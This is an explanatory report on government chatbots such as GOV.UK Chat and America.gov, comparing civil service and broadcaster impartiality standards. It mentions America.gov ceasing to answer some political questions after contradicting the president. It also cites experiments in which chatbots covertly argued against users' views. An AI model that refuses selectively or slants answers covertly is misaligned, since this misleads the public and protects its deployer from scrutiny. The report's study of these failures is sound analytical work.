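# Government chatbots and neutrality toward the government that deploys them

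## What government chatbots do and what neutrality would ask of them

A government chatbot is a conversational AI system that a public body runs to answer the public's questions. Recent examples include Britain's GOV.UK Chat and the United States' America.gov. Most questions are routine, such as how to renew a passport or which benefits a new parent can claim, but some have answers that are awkward for the government. A learner driver might ask, "Why have I waited five months for a driving test?" Suppose the testing agency has missed its waiting-time target for two years and the state auditor has blamed poor planning. An honest answer would include both facts, and it would appear under the logo of the government responsible for the delay.

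A chatbot's deployer is the government whose ministers or agencies run it and can change it. Neutrality toward the deployer means applying the same standard to facts and arguments about that government as to those about anyone else. It does not require equal amounts of praise and blame. If the queue for a public service is long, a neutral chatbot gives its length, whichever party is in office.

The definition leaves out tools that only officials use, such as Parlex, a British research assistant that searches parliamentary debates for civil servants. It also leaves out commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, although the technology is often the same. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude model, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). America.gov uses Google's AI to draw on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot*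 (Oberoi, 2026). The difference is that a government controls the chatbot it runs. It chooses the documents and instructions, and has a stake in some of the answers.

"Government" can refer to three things here. The state consists of the permanent agencies, courts and records. The government of the day is the elected politicians now in office, and the governing party is the organisation that will campaign for them at the next election. In the driving-test case, the agency belongs to the state, the transport minister to the government of the day, and a manifesto promise to cut waiting times to the party. A government chatbot can reasonably explain the minister's policy as policy, but it should not campaign for the party. Keeping party politics out would not guarantee neutrality, because an agency's officials may prefer a flattering account of their work under any minister.

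### From question to answer

A chatbot's answers are generated by a language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Governments usually buy the model from a company. It comes with general information, some of it old or wrong, and with tendencies such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. The operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every question and that users normally cannot see. A system prompt can set the tone and limit the subject matter, and it could also direct the model to follow a political line.

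Three other parts work with the model. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a chosen set of documents and has the model answer from the results, so that answers stay close to official text. A question router sorts each question by type, which determines how the system handles it. Guardrails are automatic checks that can block a question before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it.

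Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, describe most of these steps for a system they built at the University of Lisbon. It is a rival to the official assistant on Portugal's gov.pt portal, which opened in January 2025 and covers more than 2,300 public services. Their system is not a government chatbot, but it uses the same portal's pages. The software compares the question with the portal's text, weighting similar meaning and shared words equally, and passes up to ten matching titles to the model. The model checks whether the question fits any of them. If it does, the software fetches up to three documents and gives them to the model with the system prompt and the question, and the model uses these to write its answer. Otherwise, the model replies that the question is outside its field and suggests rephrasing it.

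If the driving-test question went through such a system, the best-matching pages would probably explain how to book, change or cancel a test. The router might accept the question and pass the model three pages about booking and nothing from the auditor. Or it might reject the question because no title mentions delays. Branco and colleagues tested their system on nine requests that sounded like public-service business but had no answer on the portal, such as how to book a vet through the national health service. The system should decline those requests, but the router can fail to distinguish a mistaken question from an embarrassing one, since neither has a matching page. The system can therefore give an evasive answer even if nobody intended it to.

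### Three kinds of hard question

Questions about service failures, like the learner driver's, are in one way the easiest to answer, because the state often publishes the relevant figures. But those figures may be in a statistical release or an audit, while the chatbot searches guidance.

Questions about corruption are harder. Someone might ask, "Did the health minister's brother win a contract without a tender?" The allegation may be at any stage from rumour to conviction, and a chatbot can err by leaving out a court's finding or by repeating an allegation as though a court had confirmed it. To answer neutrally, the chatbot should state who has alleged what and how far the case has gone, in the same words it would use about an opposition mayor in the same position.

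Questions about opposition positions often have no single factual answer. An answer to "Why does the opposition want to scrap the new housing rules?" should give the opposition's reasons in terms its supporters would recognise as their own, along with the government's reply. Official guidance explains the rules in force, so a chatbot that draws only on guidance will usually have only the government's side.

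### Four ways an answer can fail

The learner driver could come away misinformed in any of these ways:

- A false statement: the chatbot gives the average wait as six weeks when the agency's own figures show twenty.
- An omission: it explains how to book a test and how to look for cancellations, and leaves out the missed target.
- A selective refusal, which means declining more often when the true answer would be unwelcome to one side: it gives waiting times under the last government and calls the same question about this one too political.
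- A one-sided framing of true facts: it opens with newly hired examiners and a record number of tests, then mentions the missed target as a challenge that the agency is tackling.

A false statement is the easiest to catch, since anyone with the official figures can check a single answer against them. Readers can notice an omission only if they already know what is missing. Selective refusal and one-sided framing are hard to establish without comparing answers to matched questions about different sides. A chatbot can also shift from one kind of answer to another. America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims and then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

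Refusing to answer can be acceptable. A chatbot that declines every question about party politics, regardless of which party would benefit, formally treats the parties alike. But the government of the day runs public services, so if the chatbot also treats complaints about those services as political, its refusals will mostly protect the government.

### How many people use them, and what they ask

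Figures on use are incomplete and measure different things. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey of mostly rich democracies, 27 of 36 countries reported using AI in public services in 2025, compared with 22 of 33 in 2023. That covers much more than chatbots, and Germany and the United States did not take part. More countries, 31 of 36, reported using AI inside the administration.

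The best count of government chatbots comes from *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, a study for the European Commission (Van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues, 2026). Trained testers visited government websites across the EU in November 2025 and found that 23% of government portals offered live support through an AI chatbot. The figure was 26% a year earlier, but the fall came from stricter classification. Most of the chatbots could handle only basic exchanges, and just 17.3% could pass a user on to a human. Many would probably struggle with the learner driver's question for reasons unrelated to politics.

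Individual systems vary widely. The OECD reports that Iceland's Askur handles 90% of the correspondence citizens send. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* that Atlanta's chatbot, which uses a much older keyword-matching technology, handled 2.58% of the city's non-emergency service requests in 2024. Singapore was still testing a government-wide chatbot in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

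GOV.UK Chat is small so far. Between its unpublicised release on 26 March 2026 and its official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app that contains it had 563,000 registered users in the same month. British ministers plainly expect more use. Their announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of the questions put to call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day. If that happens, many people will get their only official account of a service from the chatbot.

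On GOV.UK Chat, demand has been strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Evidence about political questions comes from commercial chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI classifiers to sort 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, recorded between 2023 and 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information, or help with drafting or with a document, and only a small minority of the political exchanges contained an opinion. The collections are not representative samples of AI users, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

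Zu's definition matters more than the percentage because it counts as political any message that engages with public power, including a question about how a benefit works or a request for help with a complaint to an agency. By that measure, nearly everything people ask a government chatbot is political. The definition also suggests that people will tend to raise hard questions through practical requests, such as asking about a late payment, more often than by challenging the minister. That may change around elections. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race, American users did not turn to AI for politics much more often, but their political messages became more opinionated and emotional.

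### Whether a chatbot's answers change political views

A slanted answer would matter even if it changed nobody's vote, because the learner driver has a right to know about the queue. Researchers have run large tests of whether such answers could also change political opinions, using chatbots that no government runs.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The models moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group when told only to be persuasive, and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. For one of the models, between 36% and 42% of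 the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

AI seems to persuade mainly through the information it supplies. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This is worrying for a public information service, whose purpose is to supply facts quickly. A selection of true facts that favours one side could persuade in the same way, though these experiments tested models instructed to persuade.

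Chatbots change views of candidates less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

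The main reason for caution about these numbers is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never met an argument about it, even after the researchers had added features to encourage such conversations.

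A government chatbot fits neither condition well. The learner driver raises the subject unprompted, so the scarcity of openings that weakened covert persuasion matters less. But the exchange is shorter: GOV.UK Chat's early users asked about two questions each, whereas conversations in the *Science* experiment averaged seven turns. A side test by Velez and colleagues is closer to a government chatbot's situation because it measured the effect of slant on a subject already under discussion. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that, unknown to them, had instructions either to present it favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version moved attitudes by a modest 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and by 0.101 three weeks later.

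A government's name on a chatbot could make it more or less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot presented as campaign outreach. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling it as AI made no real difference, but showing people its persuasive purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Users who suspect that the government has an interest in the answer might discount what its chatbot says in the same way. Others might trust it more because it is official.

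No published experiment appears to have tested whether answers from a chatbot bearing a government's name change people's political views. Researchers have mostly studied whether people would use government chatbots. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (2025), for instance, presented Estonians with written scenarios and found that perceived usefulness and trust in technology were associated with the intention to use one.

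## Impartiality rules for civil servants and public broadcasters

Democracies already have impartiality rules for people paid with public money to inform the public, but the rules differ by job. A press officer in a health ministry must serve any elected government equally well, while a health correspondent at a public broadcaster must judge every government by the same standard and report what its critics say. The officials who run GOV.UK Chat are civil servants, so the press officer's rules already apply to them. No government appears to have adopted the correspondent's rules for its chatbot, although those rules come closer to neutrality toward the deployer.

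### Serving the government of the day

*The Civil Service code*, which the UK government last updated in 2015, sets out four core values for officials: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must set out facts truthfully, correct errors as soon as possible, and not "deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others". To be politically impartial, they must serve the government well whatever its party, and in a way that would let them work for its opponents after an election. They may not use public resources for party purposes.

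An official who told a learner driver that the wait for a test was six weeks, knowing it was twenty, would plainly break this code. The code is less clear about omissions. Its explicit ban on ignoring "inconvenient facts" covers giving advice and making decisions, and it has no matching sentence about informing the public. Officials also need authority to disclose official information. A press officer who accurately explains how to book a test but doesn't mention the missed target has probably complied.

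Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the code must require civil servants to be honest and objective and to serve the administration "whatever its political complexion". Only Parliament can remove these minimum requirements, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The government can change other parts of the code by laying a revision before Parliament. Civil servants who receive an improper instruction can complain to their managers and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. If that fails and they still cannot carry out the instruction, they must resign. The code gives members of the public no comparable way to complain.

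The Armstrong Memorandum sets out whom British civil servants serve. Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, issued it two weeks after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting in February 1985. Ponting, a defence official, had leaked papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, printed the memorandum in full. Under its terms, the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from" the elected government. Officials must give their minister honest advice, welcome or not, and then carry out the minister's decision with equal energy whether or not they agree with it. Ministers decide what information the government releases, when and how, whether to Parliament, the media or individuals.

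Under this arrangement, officials are expected to be candid in private and loyal in public. A government chatbot has only the public role, with no minister to warn that a policy is failing. A chatbot modelled on the memorandum would therefore be loyal to the government without giving the frank advice that is supposed to balance that loyalty.

Ministers have less control over information than they had in 1985. The civil service revised the memorandum, most recently as *The Armstrong Memorandum* (1996), and Parliament later passed a freedom of information law and put official statistics under an independent authority. Statisticians now publish figures such as hospital waiting times on dates announced in advance, whether or not the figures suit the minister, so a chatbot that repeats them discloses nothing a minister could have withheld.

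Officials also explain policy to the public, and explanation can turn into advocacy. Grube (2015), in *The requirement for civil servants to "promote" government policy*, traces the problem to the Fulton Committee, which recommended in 1968 that officials take a larger public role in explaining the work of government. He argues that people will inevitably see officials as partisan once they actively promote a contested policy.

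Referendums put further strain on civil service impartiality, and Rutter gives the 2014 vote on Scottish independence as an example. Officials in London worked on the case for keeping the union, while officials in Edinburgh, members of the same civil service, prepared the case for leaving it. Both groups were properly serving their own governments. If each government had run a chatbot, the two could have given opposite answers about an independent Scotland's currency, and both would have met the civil service standard.

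### Limits before elections

British governments tighten these rules by convention in the weeks before a general election. Departments postpone new announcements and publicity campaigns, but they continue to answer factual questions, treat requests from the parties even-handedly and publish statistics that were already scheduled. During this period, a chatbot could keep giving hospital waiting times, but its operators should not add a new page of ministerial achievements to the documents it searches.

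Germany has a stricter rule, set by its Federal Constitutional Court. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, complained that the federal government had used public money for advertisements and brochures praising its record before the 1976 election. In March 1977 the court ruled largely in their favour. It accepted that a democracy needs government publicity, because citizens cannot judge policies that nobody has explained to them. But it held that a government may not use state resources to help or harm parties in an election, because voters must decide without the state steering their choice and parties must have equal chances.

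The court listed signs that government publicity has become campaigning: content that promotes the governing parties or disparages their opponents, presentation that outweighs the information, and a volume that rises as the election approaches. In the final phase of a campaign, the government must show the greatest restraint and may not publish even accurate reports of its work and successes. It may still give people information they urgently need.

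This part of the ruling is directly relevant to one-sided framing. A government may lawfully publish a list of its true achievements for most of a parliamentary term but not near its end, because the list's effect on the election matters as well as its accuracy. However, the judgment came five months after the election, which the government had won.

In 2020 the same court applied the principle to a ministry website. It held that Horst Seehofer, then interior minister, had been free to attack the opposition party AfD in an interview, but that his ministry had violated the party's right to equal treatment by posting the interview on its site. A chatbot that searched the site and repeated the attack would raise the same problem, even if its operators had given it no instructions about the AfD.

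In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 restricts election activity by federal employees other than the president and vice-president. They may not use their official authority to affect an election, or engage in political activity while on duty or in a government building. Political activity means activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office, so praise for a policy usually falls outside the definition. Enforcement against senior staff depends partly on the president. In 2019 the office that investigates violations recommended dismissing Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser, for repeated breaches, but President Trump kept her in the job.

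### Propaganda and government speech in the United States

Since 1951, Congress has also attached a ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" to its annual spending laws. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, applies the ban to material that exaggerates an agency's importance, is purely partisan or conceals that the government produced it.

Two GAO decisions from 2004 show how much this still allows. Both concerned the health department's publicity for a new law on prescription drugs for older people. GAO found the department's flyer and advertisements lawful despite notable omissions and other weaknesses. It objected to videos that imitated television news reports without telling viewers where they came from. An official chatbot carries the government's name, so a selective answer from it would probably resemble the flyer more than the videos.

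A disappointed user also has little recourse under the US Constitution. American courts hold that the First Amendment limits the government's regulation of other people's speech but generally not the government's own speech. Under this government speech doctrine, an official anti-smoking campaign need not give tobacco companies equal space. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to beef advertising in 2005 and to monuments in a public park in 2009. It reasoned that a government has to take positions to govern, and that voters who dislike its message can replace it.

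No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are government speech, but America.gov's answers seem likely to qualify. If they do, citizens would have no First Amendment right to hear the opposition's case from the chatbot. Voters also have trouble holding the government accountable for its speech when they cannot tell that it is speaking. Justice David Souter made that objection in a case about beef advertisements credited to "America's Beef Producers". Users of a government chatbot can see who runs it, but not which instructions or missing documents shaped its answers.

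Human employees have some free speech protection that a chatbot lacks. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Education Department inserted text blaming Democratic senators into its employees' automatic email replies. A federal judge ruled the following month that this violated the employees' right to free speech. That argument would not be available if an agency put the same text into its chatbot's system prompt, because no one would be forced to speak. Other rules, including the propaganda ban and the federal rules on unbiased AI, might still prohibit it.

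### Due impartiality at the BBC

Public broadcasters have a different duty from civil servants. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines require the highest level of impartiality in news and "due weight" for events, opinions and the main strands of argument. According to the BBC's *Guidance* on impartiality, what counts as "due" depends on the subject, the type of content and what the audience is likely to expect. The 2025 guidelines put impartiality ahead of accuracy in the running order, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

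Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, sets similar requirements for broadcasters in section five of its Broadcasting Code, which Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explains. News must be duly accurate and duly impartial, and broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly. On major matters of political controversy or current public policy, they must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give each its due weight. In earlier guidance, Ofcom also told broadcasters to consider how viewers were likely to perceive a news report, as well as its content. The same consideration would apply to a chatbot answer that opens with newly hired examiners and leaves the missed target until last.

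Neither set of rules requires equal time. The BBC's guidelines warn against false equivalence and allow journalists to make evidence-based judgements and focus their scrutiny on one position. If official figures show that waiting times have risen, a correspondent should report the rise as a fact and need not find someone to deny it. In 2018 Ofcom found that a BBC radio programme had broken the accuracy rule because its presenter failed to challenge a former chancellor's false claims about global temperatures.

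The BBC must also apply the standard to itself. Its rules call for separating the journalists who report a story about the BBC from the managers who present the BBC's side. Its record is mixed. In 2011 the programme *Newsnight* dropped an investigation into sexual abuse by Jimmy Savile, a BBC star who had recently died, while other parts of the BBC prepared tributes to him. An outside review later called the decision flawed, though made in good faith. In 2012 another BBC programme, *Panorama*, investigated what had gone wrong. The next month the director-general resigned, hours after a BBC radio presenter had questioned him on air about a further *Newsnight* failure. A ministry's press office would be unlikely to question its own minister that way.

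Until recently, Ofcom's content standards applied to the BBC's programmes but not to its website. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* follows from a December 2025 change to the BBC's agreement with the government. The change requires Ofcom to draw up standards for the BBC's online material, including standards of impartiality. Regulators can therefore extend due impartiality from broadcasts to written text, but a chatbot writes a new text for every user, so there is no single edition to inspect.

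### What happened to the Voice of America firewall

The BBC's independence depends partly on its charter and its large domestic audience. Voice of America (VOA), the international broadcaster founded by the US government during the Second World War, relies more on a legal barrier known as the firewall. VOA's early broadcasts built credibility by reporting Allied defeats as well as victories. Congress wrote this principle into the *VOA Charter* (1976), which requires accurate, objective and comprehensive news. It also requires VOA to present US policy clearly, along with responsible discussion of it.

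The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) oversees Voice of America (VOA). According to USAGM's *Editorial Independence Guidance Document* (2025), a firewall protects newsrooms from interference by anyone in the government, including the agency's own chief executive, although broadcasts must be consistent with broad US foreign policy objectives. USAGM says on its website that editors and reporters make the final decisions on what to cover and how. VOA traditionally put the official view in clearly labelled editorials, separate from the news.

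In March 2025 President Trump, who had called Voice of America's coverage anti-American propaganda, ordered cuts to the legal minimum. Kari Lake, the official in charge, fired contractors, put more than 1,000 employees on paid leave and reduced the number of language services from 49 to six, according to NPR's *Voice of America staffers sue, alleging Kari Lake put on propaganda* (2026). The network had been reaching more than 360 million people a week by official estimates.

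The journalists' lawsuit, filed in March 2026, alleges that political appointees then shaped what remained. The Persian service broadcast an hour-long admiring retrospective on Trump's first year back in office, and a USAGM executive gave political commentary on camera without the usual label. The plaintiffs also say that broadcasts about the war with Iran omitted deaths from American air strikes and "barely mentioned" the bombing of a school, as PBS reported. These claims are still in litigation, but if they are true, most of the distortion came from omission and framing.

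Judges have enforced parts of the law. In March 2026 one ruled Lake's actions unlawful and ordered full-time staff back to work. On 10 November a federal appeals court held that the agency's leaders could not fire VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the approval of an independent, bipartisan board (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). But Trump had removed the board's members in 2025, and six of its seven seats were empty. The law professor Jonathan Adler points out that the board cannot currently remove anyone, and he expects the administration to seek further review (Reason, *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?*, 2026).

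By then much of the damage was done. In October 2026 VOA was broadcasting in only eight languages, none of them English, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by the campaign site Save VOA. The firewall protected the director's job better than it protected the network's broadcasts. A similar law for a government chatbot would need to protect the chatbot's budget and documents as well as the person in charge.

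Without a specific law, staff may have even less protection. In September 2026, in a case that is still ongoing, a judge refused to block the Pentagon from firing three staff of *Stars and Stripes*, a military newspaper it partly funds. Two of them had spoken to CBS News about possible military censorship. The judge reasoned that they had given the interviews as part of their official duties, which weakened their First Amendment claim (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*).

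### Does due impartiality work in practice?

Researchers at Cardiff University tested the BBC's standard by counting who appeared in its news under governments of different parties. The BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, commissioned the study, and *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review Content Analysis*, by Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues, describes it in full. The researchers examined weekday coverage of immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the European Union from 15 October to 15 November in 2007, under Labour, and in the same weeks of 2012, under a Conservative-led coalition. The sample contained 500 stories and 2,165 appearances by people or organisations that the BBC quoted or mentioned.

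| Appearances as sources | 2007, Labour government | 2012, Conservative-led government |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prime minister | 46 | 53 |
| Leader of the opposition | 27 | 15 |
| Cabinet and other ministers | 90 | 67 |
| Opposition frontbenchers | 46 | 15 |
| All Labour sources | 135 | 74 |
| All Conservative sources | 123 | 136 |

Government politicians appeared more often than opposition politicians in both years, but the gap was wider in 2012. In 2007, the Labour prime minister appeared 1.7 times as often as the Conservative opposition leader. In 2012, the Conservative prime minister appeared 3.5 times as often as the Labour leader. The ratio of ministers to their opposition counterparts rose from about two to one to more than four to one.

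These figures count appearances, not minutes, though they are often described as airtime, and a minister may appear in order to answer criticism. Berry (2013), in *Hard Evidence*, nevertheless took them, with other findings, as evidence that the BBC leaned toward the Conservatives. The original report was more cautious. Labour was near the end of a long period in office in 2007, while the coalition was fairly new in 2012, and the sample covered only three subjects and one month of each year. Coverage of the European Union, which divided the Conservatives, also grew from 34% of the stories to 50%. Because the study covers only one period for each party in government, it cannot separate a preference for Conservatives from the effects of these differences.

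The advantage for whoever holds office is better supported, since it appeared under both parties. In the later journal article, *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism?*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues (2016) found that a government source typically came first, followed by an opposition source. Politicians' share of all sources rose from 49% in 2007 to 55% in 2012, even though the BBC had promised a wider range of opinion after a 2007 review. If an independent newsroom puts the government's view first by habit, a chatbot that searches mainly government pages will probably do so more often.

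Fear of being accused of bias can also distort coverage. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues cite BBC journalists who thought others at the corporation overcorrected because critics so often called it left-wing. *70 per cent of politician claims receive little or no scrutiny* reports on a Cardiff study of ten weeks of television news before the 2026 elections in Britain, which concluded that impartiality rules had restricted scrutiny of the parties. The BBC's guidelines permit that scrutiny, but journalists may still find it safer to quote a claim and a reply than to judge which is right. A language model instructed to be balanced could easily do the same.

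Deciding how much weight each party is due has become harder as British politics has fragmented. Cunliffe (2025) describes criticism of the BBC and ITN after researchers found that their main evening bulletins had covered Reform UK much more than the Liberal Democrats. Reform led the polls but had only a handful of MPs, while the Liberal Democrats had many more. In a survey of 2,153 people reported by PoliticsHome, one group was asked about two unnamed parties, one ahead in the polls and the other with more MPs. Of that group, 60% wanted equal airtime for both, 13% favoured the party ahead in the polls, and 12% favoured the party with more MPs. A chatbot asked for "the opposition's view" would also have to choose whether to weight parties by polling, by seats or equally.

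Few studies comparable to the Cardiff work examine civil servants' answers to the public, partly because those answers are not broadcast. None shows how often press officers omit an inconvenient figure.

### One question, three answers

The question "Have hospital waiting times risen under this government?" illustrates the difference between the standards. Suppose the typical wait for planned treatment was 13 weeks when the government took office, reached 16 last winter and is now 15. Ministers blame strikes and the backlog they inherited. The state auditor has found that strikes explain less than half of the increase. The opposition blames the cancellation of a hospital building programme.

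A conscientious civil servant could answer:

> Yes. The typical wait for planned treatment is now 15 weeks, compared with 13 when the government took office. It has fallen from a peak of 16 weeks last winter. The government is opening 40 new treatment centres and aims to reduce the typical wait to 12 weeks.

Everything the official says in this answer is true, and the official concedes the main point. Mentioning only the fall from 16 weeks would mislead someone who had asked about the whole period, so the code's honesty rule should forbid it. But the official can leave out the auditor and the opposition. In the last weeks before a German election, even the sentence about treatment centres might come too close to reporting the government's successes.

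A broadcaster following due impartiality could answer:

> Yes, the typical wait is 15 weeks, up from 13 when the government took office, though down from 16 last winter. Ministers blame strikes and an inherited backlog. The state auditor found that strikes explain less than half of the increase. The opposition blames the government for cancelling new hospitals, but none of those would have opened by now.

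This version checks both sides' explanations against the evidence. It is less comfortable for the government than the civil servant's answer, and it gives the opposition's claim no more credit than the facts support.

A chatbot limited to services might answer:

> I can't compare governments' records. The typical wait for planned treatment is 15 weeks. You can check the wait at your local hospital, and you may be able to choose another with a shorter wait.

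Someone waiting for an operation might find this the most useful of the three, but would not learn from it whether the service had got worse.

### Choosing a standard for a chatbot

The main argument for treating a chatbot like a civil servant is that ministers answer to Parliament and voters for what their departments tell people. The officials who write a system prompt are unelected and would have no obvious right to use a public service to campaign against a minister, even if they sincerely believed the minister's policy was failing. The civil service code is also familiar, survives changes of government and already binds those officials. If a minister told them to make the chatbot hide published waiting times, the minister would be asking them to mislead the public, and they could complain.

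That safeguard works only if somebody recognises the instruction as improper. Gaps in the document collection may arise without any instruction, and the civil service standard gives nobody a clear duty to fill them, so it can ensure truthful answers more reliably than complete ones.

Due impartiality, the broadcaster's standard, better fits how people use chatbots. A search engine shows several sources, and a press officer's statement usually reaches the public through a journalist who can add the other side. A chatbot gives its answer directly to the user, so nobody else can add the auditor's finding before the user reads it. The standard also offers a workable way to include criticism without treating all of it as equally sound.

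The broadcaster model depends on safeguards that a government chatbot lacks unless the government creates them. The BBC has editors whom ministers do not employ, a regulator that hears complaints, and competitors that report its mistakes. Voice of America shows how much a determined administration can undo even when Congress has established such safeguards by law. Without them, officials would have to summarise the opposition's case fairly while working for its rivals. A partial solution is to rely on criticism that other public bodies have already published, such as audits, court judgments and parliamentary reports. The answer about hospitals would then include the auditor's criticism without requiring a ministry to decide which party had the better argument.

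Some people would reject both models and keep the state's chatbot out of politics. Citizens can find political argument in newspapers, from parties and through commercial chatbots, and they have good reason to distrust a government's account of its own record. If the chatbot never summarises political disputes, officials cannot slant its summaries. The rule is also easier to apply evenly, because the chatbot could decline to assess the opposition's housing plan and the government's alike.

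A services-only rule works well for questions such as which party has the better leader. Questions about hospital waits are harder because they concern a service patients use and are also political. A services-only chatbot could still give published performance figures, including earlier ones, and leave the explanations to others. Refusing to give the figures would protect the government, so the fairness of the rule depends on who decides which questions count as political. In a government chatbot, officials or software they have configured make that decision.

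## How GOV.UK Chat sorts and refuses questions

In GOV.UK Chat, a language model makes most of those decisions, following categories and rules written by civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website. GDS has explained much of the system in blog posts, developer documents and a formal transparency record. But it has changed the system a good deal since the first trials, and the fullest descriptions are of a version that only a few hundred people used.

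| | Web pilot, from November 2024 | App pilot, October 2025 | Public version, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 recruited users | 641 testers | Anyone signed in to the GOV.UK app |
| Subjects | Business | Public services generally | Public services generally |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | A Claude model, version not announced |

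The two most detailed accounts, both from the Government Digital Service, describe the app pilot. They are the transparency record *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025) and the engineering blog post *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which appeared the day after the official launch but describes the version tested in 2025. Developer documents updated since March 2026 suggest that the public version keeps the same general design.

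### One question, step by step

In the app pilot, software first searched every question for personal data. It looked for patterns such as an @ sign inside a string of text or 16 digits in a row, and rejected any question that seemed to contain an email address, phone number or card number. If the learner driver asked, "Why have I waited five months for a driving test?" and pasted in a booking confirmation containing any of these details, they would have had to delete them and try again. The public version also filters out personal information.

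A language model also checks the question for jailbreaking, an attempt to trick a chatbot into producing something its operator has forbidden. Users made 508 such attempts across the two pilots and the system blocked them all, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). An ordinary complaint about driving tests should pass this check.

At the question router, a language model identifies what the user wants and chooses one of several responses predefined by GDS. The categories of message include greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer. The choice depends on how the model interprets the question rather than on a fixed series of tests.

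The model might treat the learner's question as a request for information and send it on to the search, or as a complaint about one person's booking, which the chatbot cannot look up. It might also ask a clarifying question, an ability GDS added because some people in the web pilot had received no answer when their wording was ambiguous. Asking whether the learner wanted an earlier date would be helpful, but it would move the conversation from the cause of the delay to ways around it.

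When a question passes the router, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches for passages of GOV.UK text with similar numbers. In the app pilot it searched about 100,000 pages, which GDS had divided at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Since the launch, the government has given the figure as 80,000 pages.

GOV.UK Chat sends Claude the best matches, the question and the system prompt. The prompt tells the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK's style. In the app pilot, GDS also told the model to ignore what it had learned in training. Claude's training data probably included news reports about driving-test delays, but under this instruction the answer should leave them out. The instruction doesn't technically prevent Claude from using them.

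If the passages cover only part of the question, the model can give a partial answer. The learner might receive instructions for changing a test date but nothing about the cause of the wait. GDS wants such replies to acknowledge their limits. When they do, the learner knows to look elsewhere.

Another language model call then checks the draft answer, and the user sees it only if it passes. The whole process took 10.7 seconds on average in GDS's tests.

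### Which pages the search can find

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the chatbot does not use most of them. The Government Digital Service filters out document types likely to contain personal data. It also removes content "deemed unsuitable for use with a chatbot-type system", but does not explain this reason further.

The chatbot uses only guidance, such as pages that tell people how to apply for something, pay for it or comply with a rule. A minister confirmed this in a written answer to the House of Lords in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The chatbot does not use all official guidance. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), it leaves out the published manuals that explain to staff at HMRC, the tax authority, how to interpret tax law.

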